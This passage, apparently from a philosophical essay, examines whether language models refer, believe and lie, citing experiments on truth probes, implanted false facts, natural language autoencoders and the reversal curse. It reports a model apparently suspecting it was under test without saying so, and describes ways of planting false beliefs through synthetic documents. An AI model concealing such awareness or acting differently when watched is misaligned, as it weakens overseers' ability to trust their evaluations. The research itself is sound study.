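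The prediction is worth testing because a model can print clues that fit Robespierre without having selected him at the start. One could rerun the conversation many times from just after the first clue, asking each time who Marion Starlight is. If the answer were always Robespierre, that would support the claim about intention. If it varied among people who fitted the clue, the name would not have referred to anyone in particular at that stage.

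### Referential profiles

Rhee accepts that a model's words can inherit reference through a chain of earlier uses, but thinks the chain leaves too much unexplained. "Paris" can name the French capital or a town in Texas, and even when it names the capital, different facts matter in a conversation about the Louvre and one about the 2015 attacks. A theory should explain how a speaker or a model uses the right ones.

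Rhee proposes that reference works through a "referential profile". For a person, the profile of "Paris" includes descriptions, memories, feelings and inferences, and the ability to tell Paris from other places and to recognise corrections. No two people have the same profile, and nobody uses their whole profile at once, but people's profiles overlap enough for them to talk about the same city. Models have no memories of visiting Paris, but Rhee argues that they can acquire a profile from the traces of human experience in text, which training turns into patterns spread over many weights and vectors. Interpretability research has found features inside models that correspond to particular entities, and Rhee counts this as indirect evidence for such profiles. Rhee concludes only that models may have a derivative form of reference.

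The proposal fits what happens to the vector for "bat", and it helps explain how a model distinguishes two bearers of the same name, which Koch's account left open. But a rich profile can't be what makes a word refer, because Luke's word referred to Peano even though he knew almost nothing about Peano and the one substantial thing he believed about Peano was actually true of Gödel.

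## Belief in AI systems

A name in a model's output can refer to Venus even if the model has no thoughts about the planet. Whether the model *believes* that Hesperus is bright tonight is a separate question that depends partly on what a belief is. Some philosophers think a belief is a stored representation with the right causal role. Others think that to believe something is to have certain dispositions, to be best interpreted as believing it, or to be in a state that depends on consciousness.

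Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, conclude that most of these accounts imply that language agents have beliefs. They define a language agent as a program that combines a language model with software for observing, remembering and planning. Their main examples are the agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a file of English sentences that starts with its job, relationships and goals, and the software adds a sentence for each observation. A language model, GPT-3.5, then picks out the relevant sentences, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent, which started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do there, and changed its plans to suit their answers.

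### A sentence in a file

Probably most philosophers of mind accept some version of the representational account. Fodor's version requires states that can be true or false and that have effects, and common-sense generalisations about belief and desire must be largely true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the Smallville agents clearly meet these conditions. The sentences in an agent's file are true or false, they affect what it does, and an observer can use them to predict what it will do next. Fodor thought that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that English is the inner language of these agents.

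A sentence can be in a file without anyone accepting it. A person can reread an old diary and no longer believe what they wrote. Experiments on implanted facts show that a language model can likewise read a false statement in its prompt and treat it merely as a claim made there. So a stored sentence can be a belief only when the model relies on it as true. The Smallville agents do seem to rely on their files, but the belief then consists of the sentence together with how the model uses it.

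A chatbot without a file that stores its representations in readable form would have to hold them in its weights or its vectors. Nobody can simply read those, so on the representational account, questions about the chatbot's beliefs require research on its internal workings.

### Dispositions, and a test with sixteen prompts

According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it, and your other beliefs, were true. He defines desire in terms of belief in the same way, so we have to look for a whole pattern of beliefs, desires and actions at once. The party planner's behaviour fits such a pattern. It talked to every resident, and it is hard to see what those conversations had in common apart from fitting the pattern. An agent that searches files, runs programs and corrects its own mistakes gives us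 much more evidence than a chatbot without tools, which can only produce text.

Interpretationists use much the same evidence, since they hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them explains its behaviour well. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether such attributions help predict what a model will do. They used three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result. For each question, they gave the model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases. In three prompts they asked how likely the answer was, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out.

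If the model has a degree of belief about a patient, a single number should explain all 16 responses. Smolin and Wilder therefore inferred a number between 0 and 1 from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. They allowed only simple relationships between this number and the responses, so that a higher number always made a "yes" decision more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for less capable models were much less accurate. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate when the researchers worked out the relationships in two of the subjects and applied them to the third.

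This is good evidence that the responses are coherent, but something much simpler could pass part of the test. Suppose a hospital calculator turned a patient's details into a risk score and answered every prompt by comparing the score with a threshold. That score would predict its answers perfectly, but few people would say that the calculator believed anything about the patient. The models differ because their responses are coherent across kidneys, card-table deceptions and experiments, and Dennett always required success over a wide range of circumstances. Smolin and Wilder admit that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Their cases were also all single decisions with two possible answers, so they provide little evidence about how a model's beliefs guide a long project.

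### If belief involves experience

Some accounts require consciousness for full belief, in addition to the right behaviour or inner representations. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something involves being disposed to have certain experiences, as well as to act and reason in certain ways. On his view, a system with the right behaviour and reasoning but no experiences would be a borderline believer. On Searle's view, and on the stronger phenomenal intentionality theories, a system that could never be conscious would have no beliefs at all.

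Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could know that they had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. Most people will probably agree. A follower of Searle can answer that we would be assuming the aliens were conscious, as we do with other people, and would stop attributing beliefs to them if we found out they were not. The example shows that we don't ordinarily check for consciousness before attributing beliefs, but it can't show that beliefs are possible without it.

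The case that current AI agents have beliefs is strong on the dispositional and interpretationist accounts and reasonable on the representational account. On any account that requires experience, it is unknown whether they have beliefs.

### Starting from what models do

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever begin with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answered somebody's question, and think it is a mistake to begin with a theory of belief instead. They argue that answering a question normally involves knowing something, and knowing something involves believing it. Making a suggestion is an action, and actions involve intentions. From such connections, and without appealing to consciousness, they conclude that advanced language models have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions.

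Cappelen and Dever also argue that making things up and reasoning badly don't show that models lack beliefs, since people do both and we still say they have beliefs. They answer the objection that a model lacks a body, or contact with what it talks about, by asking whether the model really lacks it and whether every human believer has it.

The argument depends on its first step, in which Cappelen and Dever must show that models answer questions in a sense that implies knowledge. A cash register also "answers" the question of what 7 and 5 make, but in a sense that implies no knowledge, and someone who doubts that models have beliefs will also doubt that they answer questions in the fuller sense. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, report one of Cappelen and Dever's reasons for accepting that models really do answer questions. ELIZA,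 a simple chatbot from the 1960s, stopped seeming like a real speaker after people had talked to it for a while, whereas current models continue to seem like one. Freire and colleagues object that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more convincing program might only produce a more convincing illusion.

The second objection is correct, but it applies to any evidence from behaviour, including our evidence about each other. A better question is whether anything we know about language models gives us a special reason to distrust the appearance of belief.

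### "It only predicts the next token"

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two common ways of explaining away the appearance that AI systems have beliefs. The better known is to point out how models work or how developers train them. According to this argument, a model computes a probability for the next token by multiplying large tables of numbers, so we don't need to suppose that it believes anything.

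Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a mechanistic explanation counts against belief only if it competes with the explanation in terms of belief and is better. Often neither condition is met. We can explain why someone reached for an umbrella by describing their neurons, and it can still be true that they thought it would rain. A sceptic who thinks the two kinds of explanation compete in machines but not in people has to say why.

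Predicting text can still involve reasoning. It covers many different tasks, and reasoning might be the best way to do some of them. For example, to predict the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to get a piece of logic right. It is also true that a model multiplies numbers, but this would be true whatever the model produced, so knowing it doesn't help us predict the output.

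The argument is stronger against some attributions than others. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that when a model describes a feeling, its training on people's descriptions of feelings is a plausible rival to the explanation that it feels something. The same may be true of an isolated sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France", which a model could repeat without doing anything else with the information. Training is a much less plausible rival to belief when the model uses the fact to plan a journey, correct a timetable and estimate a fare.

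### Playing a part

A different worry is that a chatbot's assertions belong to a character. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of chatbots as role-playing. Their example was a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have an object in mind. If a user asks for the final answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. The model had not chosen an object, though it acted like a player who had.

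This is a good reason to doubt that the model believed "the object is a mouse" before it named a mouse, but not to doubt every belief we might attribute to it. An actor who plays a doctor has plenty of beliefs, even though he doesn't believe the character's diagnoses. We can try to tell whether the model believes a claim or is only playing a role by checking whether it drops the claim when it has a reason to stop pretending, and whether it uses the claim in tasks where the role is irrelevant.

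### Wrong and inconsistent answers

Sceptics also point to models' failures. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should suspect that the student memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model succeeds at a task but fails when the wording changes slightly, it may never have had the ability we credited it with.

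Some failures have other explanations. Models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they typically received the word as pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. That is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon who sees the boy says "that boy is my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the user had changed the riddle so that the mother died in the crash. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many say two, although they know the story is about Noah.

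The comparison with people shows that an isolated failure proves little, but not that the model has the belief. Inconsistency is more damaging to claims about belief than to claims about arithmetic. If a system affirmed or denied something depending on how the question was worded, with no pattern behind its answers, an interpreter would have no belief to attribute to it.

Human beliefs break the laws of probability, so if belief required perfect coherence, nobody would have any. The important question is therefore how inconsistent a model is. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) examined sets of factual statements that were true, false or neither, and found little exact coherence by the standards of the formal theory of probability it used. It concludes that coherence comes in degrees, and that how strongly a model holds a belief differs from how stable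 that belief is among the model's other beliefs. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, more capable models were less incoherent, which we would not expect if incoherence came from the nature of text prediction.

### Truth probes

On the representational account, behaviour can't settle whether a model has beliefs, and researchers have been looking inside models for states that track the truth. They usually record a model's vectors while it processes statements labelled true or false, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that such a classifier labelled statements correctly 71 to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Collin Burns and colleagues had already developed a method that needs no labels, which searches for a direction among the vectors that gives a statement and its negation opposite values.

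Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tried probes of both kinds on new material. Probes that worked on plain statements often failed when the researchers added "not", so they had evidently latched on to something that went along with truth in the original examples. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

- **Accuracy.** The state is usually right about matters on which the model is well informed.
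- **Coherence.** If the state marks a statement as true, it marks the negation as false, and so on for other logical relations.
- **Uniformity.** The same kind of state does this for geography, medicine and everything else.
- **Use.** The model relies on the state when it produces its outputs.

Accuracy matters for attributing beliefs, even though beliefs can be false, because we can't identify what a state represents unless it is right fairly often. Davidson's interpreter found this with Kurt.

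Detecting information with a probe doesn't establish that the network uses it, because information can be present in the network's internal activity without affecting anything. Researchers have to change that activity and see how the network responds. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes a 2023 example in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on moves in the board game Othello. Probes could detect from its internal activity whether there was a black piece on a given square. When the researchers altered the activity to indicate a white piece there, the network chose moves that suited a white piece.

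### Making a model believe something false

Researchers have since tried to create beliefs as well as detect them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gave a model false facts and tested how deeply it believed them. The 24 facts ranged from plausible news from after the model's training ended to obvious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One of the 24 was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

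The researchers compared three ways of teaching a false claim to Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. They stated the claim in the prompt, edited the weights that seemed to store the true fact, or trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted. Then they checked whether the model used the claim where nobody had mentioned it. A model that believes the false claim about cakes should write the wrong temperature into a program for a smart oven, and account for that temperature when estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance.

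Models that were prompted or trained on documents passed these tests for most facts, while edited models did badly. Slocum and colleagues also told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model, but they held the most blatant falsehoods less firmly. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

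That model fits Schwitzgebel's idea of a borderline believer well, whether or not it has experiences. It was not pretending in any ordinary sense, because the physics problems contained no request to pretend. But someone who fully believed the law would not have marked the law as a mistake.

The internal evidence was also mixed. Standard truth probes classed most of the claims as true after either prompting or document training. But prompted models gave up many of those claims in argument, so a claim can pass a truth probe without being a settled belief. The researchers then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and built probes to separate the false from the true. These probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still have believed the falsehoods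 that the probes caught, because the artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and the probes may have responded to that.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to instill beliefs as conveniently as prompting does and as deeply as training does. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about false facts, each preceded by a tag stating the fact. They then put a new fact in the tag and asked the model about it. A response counted only if the model acted on the fact and didn't mention the tag or the prompt as its source. The share of responses that counted rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% with 10,000.

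The original model often went along with a fact but attributed it to its source, so the low starting figure doesn't mean that it rejected nine facts in ten. To test whether training had changed more than this habit of attribution, Sutradhar and Roger translated the model's internal activity into the words it favoured at each point and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared when the original model processed a false fact, but were rare after training.

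This makes simple role-play less likely, though a lack of words for falsehood is not the same as a belief. The trained model also gave way under repeated challenge more often than models trained on a single fact. The researchers then rewarded it for not naming its source, which raised the rate again. They warn that this makes the score harder to trust, because the training closely resembled the test. When they say that a model believes a fact, they mean only that it behaves as if it does.

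### A log of everything a system thinks

Each of these experiments tests a claim that the researchers chose in advance. Chalmers proposes a far more ambitious method, which he calls thought logging, that would record an AI system's propositional attitudes as they occur. In his chess example, the log would contain the goal of winning, the judgement, with 0.8 confidence, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move.

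A log of an AI system's thoughts has to include both the attitude and the whole proposition. If we know only that the system's concepts of killing and humans are active, it might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. If we know only that it represents an earthquake, it might be predicting one or trying to cause one. Chalmers calls the search for attitudes and propositions "propositional interpretability". He would count a thermostat's target temperature as a goal in a generalised sense, so that engineers can do this work without first deciding whether machines have minds.

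No existing method comes close to producing such a log. Someone has to choose the proposition before using a probe, and probes work better for belief than for goals. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activity down into millions of features without anyone specifying what to look for, but these features resemble concepts rather than complete thoughts. One feature found in an Anthropic model, for example, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is not a reliable log either, because it can leave out or misstate what produced the answer.

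A complete log would also be infinite, because anyone who believes that Hesperus is a planet is disposed to accept that it is a planet or a teapot, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or only the most important ones.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in English and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The more closely the rebuilt vector matched the original, the higher the reward for the description. The researchers did not have to choose a list of propositions, and the descriptions captured 60 to 80% of the variation among vectors.

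In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, a description of its internal activity mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and pushed the model's activity in the direction of the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the description had picked out something the model used.

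The descriptions still fall well short of Chalmers's log. The one for the couplet consisted mostly of remarks about comic verse and guesses at how the line might continue. The researchers themselves concluded that the model was *planning* to write "rabbit". Nothing in the description distinguished a plan from a prediction about somebody else's poem, a distinction that Chalmers's log would have to make in every entry.

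The descriptions also contain plain mistakes. For a text about a royal dynasty, one might name a king the text never mentions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that the training allows this because a description that gets only the gist right can still produce a good match. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the problem in 40 conversations. Its scoring method distinguished the right vector's description from descriptions of other vectors in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one, two or four claims made false, the method picked the original only 56 to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

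Given that record, the method is much better at identifying the subject a model is processing than what the model believes about that subject. More training won't necessarily fix this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method to draw on several layers at once and reduced the number of false claims, but found that long training could make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks.

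### Which thing has the belief?

If there are beliefs in an AI system, the model's weights are one candidate for what has them, since they store what the model learned in training and are the same in every conversation. Chalmers compares such stored information to a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and the vectors active at a given moment to an occurrent judgement.

In Smallville, all the agents used the same GPT-3.5 model, but each had its own file, and only the party planner's file started with the goal of holding a party. The model's weights therefore can't be the believer. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account, beliefs and desires belong to an agent, which consists of a file, some software and the use of a shared model.

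An ordinary conversation can have the same role as the file. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason in writing about cases such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning for each case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So with the same weights and the same evidence, one conversation can lead to the view that a player is the werewolf and another to the view that the player is innocent.

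It would be odd to say that the weights believe both verdicts. It is simpler to attribute each verdict on the player to the conversation that reached it, and the knowledge of how Werewolf works to whatever all the conversations share. The same distinction applies to the experiments on implanted facts. Training on documents about cakes affects every later conversation, while a fact in a tag affects only the conversations that contain the tag.

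The character that a model portrays is a third candidate, and the hardest to separate from the others. If a user asks for a dialogue about ghosts between a believer and a sceptic, the model portrays two characters with opposite views and may hold neither view itself. The helpful assistant that most users meet is also a character in a sense, but it appears in nearly every conversation and acts through the model's tools. If any character a model portrays has real beliefs rather than fictional ones, it is most likely the assistant.

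### False outputs and lies

Roughly, a liar says something they believe to be false, usually to make someone else believe it. So whether a false output is a lie depends on what the system believes, and on which system we mean.

A model can produce the same false sentence for different reasons. Suppose it tells a user to bake a cake at 450°F. If developers trained it on documents written as if this were correct, and it defends the claim against every challenge, it has made a mistake. If it read the figure in its prompt and is going along with it, it is closer to an employee repeating the company's position. If it represents 350°F as correct and says 450°F to spoil the cake, it is lying, assuming it has beliefs and intentions at all.

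Tests for lying therefore need a separate measure of belief. In 2025 Richard Ren and colleagues introduced a test called MASK, which records a model's answer under neutral conditions and then checks whether the model contradicts it when pressured to. As Smolin and Wilder observe, this assumes that models have beliefs that questioning can reveal. It also compares answers from different conversations. If beliefs belonged entirely to individual conversations, a contradiction between two of them would be more like a disagreement between two people than a lie. This is a difficulty for conclusions a model reaches by reasoning during a conversation, but a much smaller one for facts it learned in training, such as baking temperatures.

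Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activity in which the model seemed to suspect it was being tested, although its output never mentioned this. They could not check the suspicion directly, but such descriptions were more common for tests than for real use, and less common when the researchers made a test more realistic. If the model did suspect a test, it left this out, which can mislead people without being a lie.

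What a model says about its judgement can also differ from what it does without any sign of deceit. Smolin and Wilder documented this in September 2026 by offering models the same choice in different words. Suppose a bet gains two points if a patient has kidney disease and loses one point otherwise. Accepting gains points on average whenever the chance of disease is above one in three, so a model should accept in exactly the cases where it would answer "yes" if told to say "yes" when the probability is above 33.3%. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt described the choice as a bet. Such a model could put the chance of disease at 40% and still turn the bet down.

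The mismatch does not show that the 40% was a lie, because the model may have been cautious about bets, as many people are, or bad at turning a probability into a decision. Its choices still varied with its estimates, so the estimates seem to have been sincere in the only sense the experiment could test. The mismatch largely disappeared in the strongest models.

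## Aspectual shape in language models

If a language model has a belief about Venus, it might represent the planet specifically as Hesperus. It might instead have a single concept of Venus that any of the planet's names activates, or only habits about which words follow the string "Hesperus". Different answers to different names don't settle which, because a model can respond to a difference in wording without having two ways of thinking about the planet.

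A difference in aspect should therefore persist when spelling and wording change, and it should affect what the model infers and does. For most purposes, it should stop mattering once the model has learned that the two names refer to the same thing.

### Changing only the name

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedirectQA, a set of questions that tests how much a model's answers depend on the name used in the question. Wikipedia redirects people who search for "NYT" to its article on The New York Times, and its editors label many such redirects by type. The researchers combined these names with simple facts, such as a person's occupation or birthplace, to make 15,888 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair ask for the same fact, but one uses the title of the Wikipedia article and the other an alternative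 name. An answer "flips" if the model is right under one name and wrong under the other.

For example, the model Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but answered that Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, is an actor. Sometimes the alternative name worked better. The same model gave the wrong sport for the footballer José García Castro but the right one for his nickname, "Pepillo II".

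In a pilot with Pythia-12B and 14,489 pairs, 23.7% of the answers flipped. This figure understates the effect because in nearly half the pairs the model was wrong under both names, so there was no correct answer to change. When the model was right under the article's title, it was wrong under the alternative name about 40% of the time.

The main study covered 13 models, the best known of which was GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, so none of them is close to today's strongest. All of them flipped on some pairs. Larger models were usually more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, but not always. Consistency also depended on the type of name:

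| Type of alternative name | Number | Example | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | 4,928 | "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy | Highest |
| Typical errors | 2,884 | "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo | Usually in between |
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 8,667 | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder | Lowest |

Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Longer versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they often share words with the usual one.

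A change in a model's answer when one name replaces another is not enough to show two aspects, because Frege's test applies only to someone who understands both expressions. A model that calls Jack Back an actor may hardly have learned the name, whereas Ava has many beliefs under both names in her example. Pythia-12B gave the right occupation for the baseball player Stan Coveleski but called "Stan Covaleski" an actor. It was reacting to a misspelling rather than thinking of him in a new way.

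The results also don't fit the view that a model treats each name as an isolated string, because some of what it learns under one name seems to be available under others. For ten of the models, Nishida and colleagues could estimate how often each name occurred in the training text. If a model stored facts separately under each name, its accuracy with a name should depend only on how common that name was. But accuracy also rose with how often the text mentioned the person or thing under *any* name. When Pythia-12B answered questions that used article titles, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.148 with total mentions, controlling for the title's frequency, and about zero with the title's frequency, controlling for total mentions. The correlation with total mentions is weak, but it was positive in all ten models.

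The researchers also asked Pythia-12B whether two names referred to the same thing, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" Its answer was yes for only a third of the true pairings and no for 71% of the false ones, an average accuracy barely better than chance. The model may just be bad at yes-or-no questions. Either way, a model's answers about whether two names refer to the same thing are a poor guide to whether it uses them that way.

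### One neuron for several spellings

There is some evidence of a single concept behind several strings inside a model. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for individual neurons that respond to one person, place or organisation. Their clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where they found a candidate neuron for each of 200 popular subjects. When they reversed the activity of the neuron for Barack Obama and amplified it threefold, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found a similarly selective loss for 131 of the 200 subjects.

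They also replaced the name in a question with the letter X and switched on one neuron for the person named. On questions that the model could answer when the name was included, the right answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63% of the time. When they switched on a neuron for someone else instead, this fell to 2%.

Yona and colleagues repeated the search for the neurons using other versions of the names. Most spellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and they got similar results for the FBI with and without the acronym, and for Paris in several languages. We would not expect this if the model had only learned which words follow which strings. But these are very famous names, and the effects of changing a neuron were weaker in the other models.

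*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely a model's vectors for the same thing cluster together. When things had several names, five older models scored between 0.66 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Scores were lower when the names looked very different. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 for the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. The same model could also separate Georgia the country from Georgia the US state. Their vectors were mixed together at first but clearly apart by the eighth layer.

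None of this shows that the models have aspects. Most people also have one concept for "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A test for aspects needs names that someone could fully understand without realising they refer to the same thing.

A test for aspectual shape also needs to treat some differences as reasonable. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) describes a method that compares a model's answers across translations and paraphrases. Borrowing loosely from Frege, it allows a translation to change the sense as long as the reference stays the same. The method therefore counts a model that answers differently in two languages as inconsistent, whatever the reason, and would count Kripke's Pierre as inconsistent too.

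### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. They also trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The models failed almost completely when asked who had directed it. The researchers called this failure to get from "A is B" to "B is A" the reversal curse. Jeon, Shin and colleagues point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) that strong models can often work out the reverse when the fact is in the prompt, so the difficulty is with facts stored in the weights.

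The reversal curse matters here because "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" present one person in two ways. Someone who learns that they are the same person can infer either description from the other. A model that can go in only one direction may have learned that one string follows another, rather than that both refer to the same person. But failure to recall something doesn't prove a lack of knowledge, since most people know the order of the alphabet and still find it hard to recite backwards.

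The simplest explanation is that training a model to predict the next token strengthens only the link from A to B, because the model never has to predict A from B. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that the deeper cause is a failure to bind two representations of the same person, one in the model's early layers when it reads the name and one in its late layers when it is about to output it. They also think that learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about others with similar names.

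To test this, Wang and Sun first gave each of many invented entities its own vector instead of a name, and trained networks on relations between them. The training data included both directions of every fact for 50,000 entities and only one direction for the rest. The networks inferred the missing directions with a score of about 0.95, where 1 means that the right answer always came first. Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-part name, like a first name and a surname, and made several entities share each part. With these names, standard networks got none of the missing directions right.

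So the networks could learn to reverse facts about concepts but not facts about names. Wang and Sun recovered much of the ability by making a network predict concepts instead of words, and more by adding a memory layer that in effect gave each name its own entry. The memory layer worked because every name in the experiment belonged to a different entity. Wang and Sun say it would hinder learning where there are synonyms, as in Ava's case with "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus".

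### Repairs that may not create one concept

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the training text. They trained a model with a billion weights on statements about 100 invented couples. When the statements were all of the form that Alice's husband is Bob, the model could not correctly answer reversed questions, such as who Bob's wife is. When they added statements that look uninformative, such as that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, its accuracy on the reversed questions rose to about 50%.

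Ma and colleagues explain this with a one-layer network, whose weights we can picture as a table of links from each name to each possible answer. Training on who each woman's husband is strengthens the link from Alice to Bob, but leaves Bob linked equally to every woman. Adding identity statements to the training data also links each name to itself. Training tends towards the simplest table that fits the data, and the simplest way to complete this pattern is to link Bob more strongly to Alice than to the other women. Frege was right that a person learns nothing new from "*a* = *a*", but training on such statements can change which questions a network can answer.

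The repair still depends heavily on the exact strings used. In the billion-weight model, the plain statement that the name of Alice is Alice did not work. With the version that worked, accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only about 10% when each name took three tokens. The model also sometimes used a shortcut that produced "Bob" as the name of Bob's wife.

Another repair is to hide words anywhere in a sentence during training and have the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this raised accuracy on reversed facts about fictional celebrities from near zero to 86% for one model and 45% for another. It worked only if training sometimes hid A, so that the model had to predict it from B. Otherwise accuracy fell to zero.

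Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked whether the repaired models had stored one fact that they could use in both directions. If so, the internal states behind the two answers should resemble each other more than the states for unrelated facts do, but the two answers' states remained far apart. A simple classifier also couldn't find any distinctive step from a fact to its reverse. The models seemed to have stored each direction separately, although the researchers admit that their classifier could have missed a more complicated link.

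Jeon and colleagues studied models that generate text by filling in hidden words in any order. They showed for a one-layer version that forward sentences and reversed questions use the same stored link. This link runs from B to A. Hiding the first word of "A is B" trains the model to predict A from B, which is still useful when a question puts B first. The link from A to B is separate, so a model can reuse a link when the word order changes without having one representation of the fact that works in both directions.

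Reversal failures persist even in models of this kind. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists several proposed explanations, including that models break names into fragments.

### What Lois Lane doesn't know

A model could think of things under aspects without understanding that other people do, as young children seem to. Conversely, because books discuss Oedipus and Superman at length, a model might learn to answer questions about what Oedipus or Superman's friends don't know without having two ways of thinking about anything itself.

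In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether models represent this feature of belief and desire reports. Their introductory example was Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is a hero but may not believe that Clark Kent is, because she doesn't know they are the same man. Their test sentences came in pairs, one using a name and the other a description of the same person or thing. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" can be true when "She wants to meet the first person in space" is false, but "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are either both true or both false.

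They trained a probe to tell the two kinds of pair apart from the internal states of GPT-2-XL and BERT-large. It succeeded every time, but it could have done so just by detecting verbs such as "wants". So they combined the two kinds of sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed only one of the names. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, where chance is 50%.

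These models are far weaker than current ones, and the test was demanding. Wu and colleagues note that people without training would probably also treat the two sentences about Gagarin as equivalent, presumably because they would read both *de re*.

Later work on belief sentences has often concerned a different problem. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) reported that models usually drew the wrong inferences about who knew or believed what. According to *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026), the KaBLE benchmark showed that models often fail to acknowledge a user's stated belief when it is false. The 2026 paper used 18 verbs instead of only "believe". But a model that handles false beliefs well might still ignore aspects, as many of the five-year-olds in Apperly and Robinson's experiments did.

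Asking a current model about Lois Lane wouldn't settle the matter, because it could repeat the textbook answer. A better test would use people and names that appear in no textbook.

### One woman with two names

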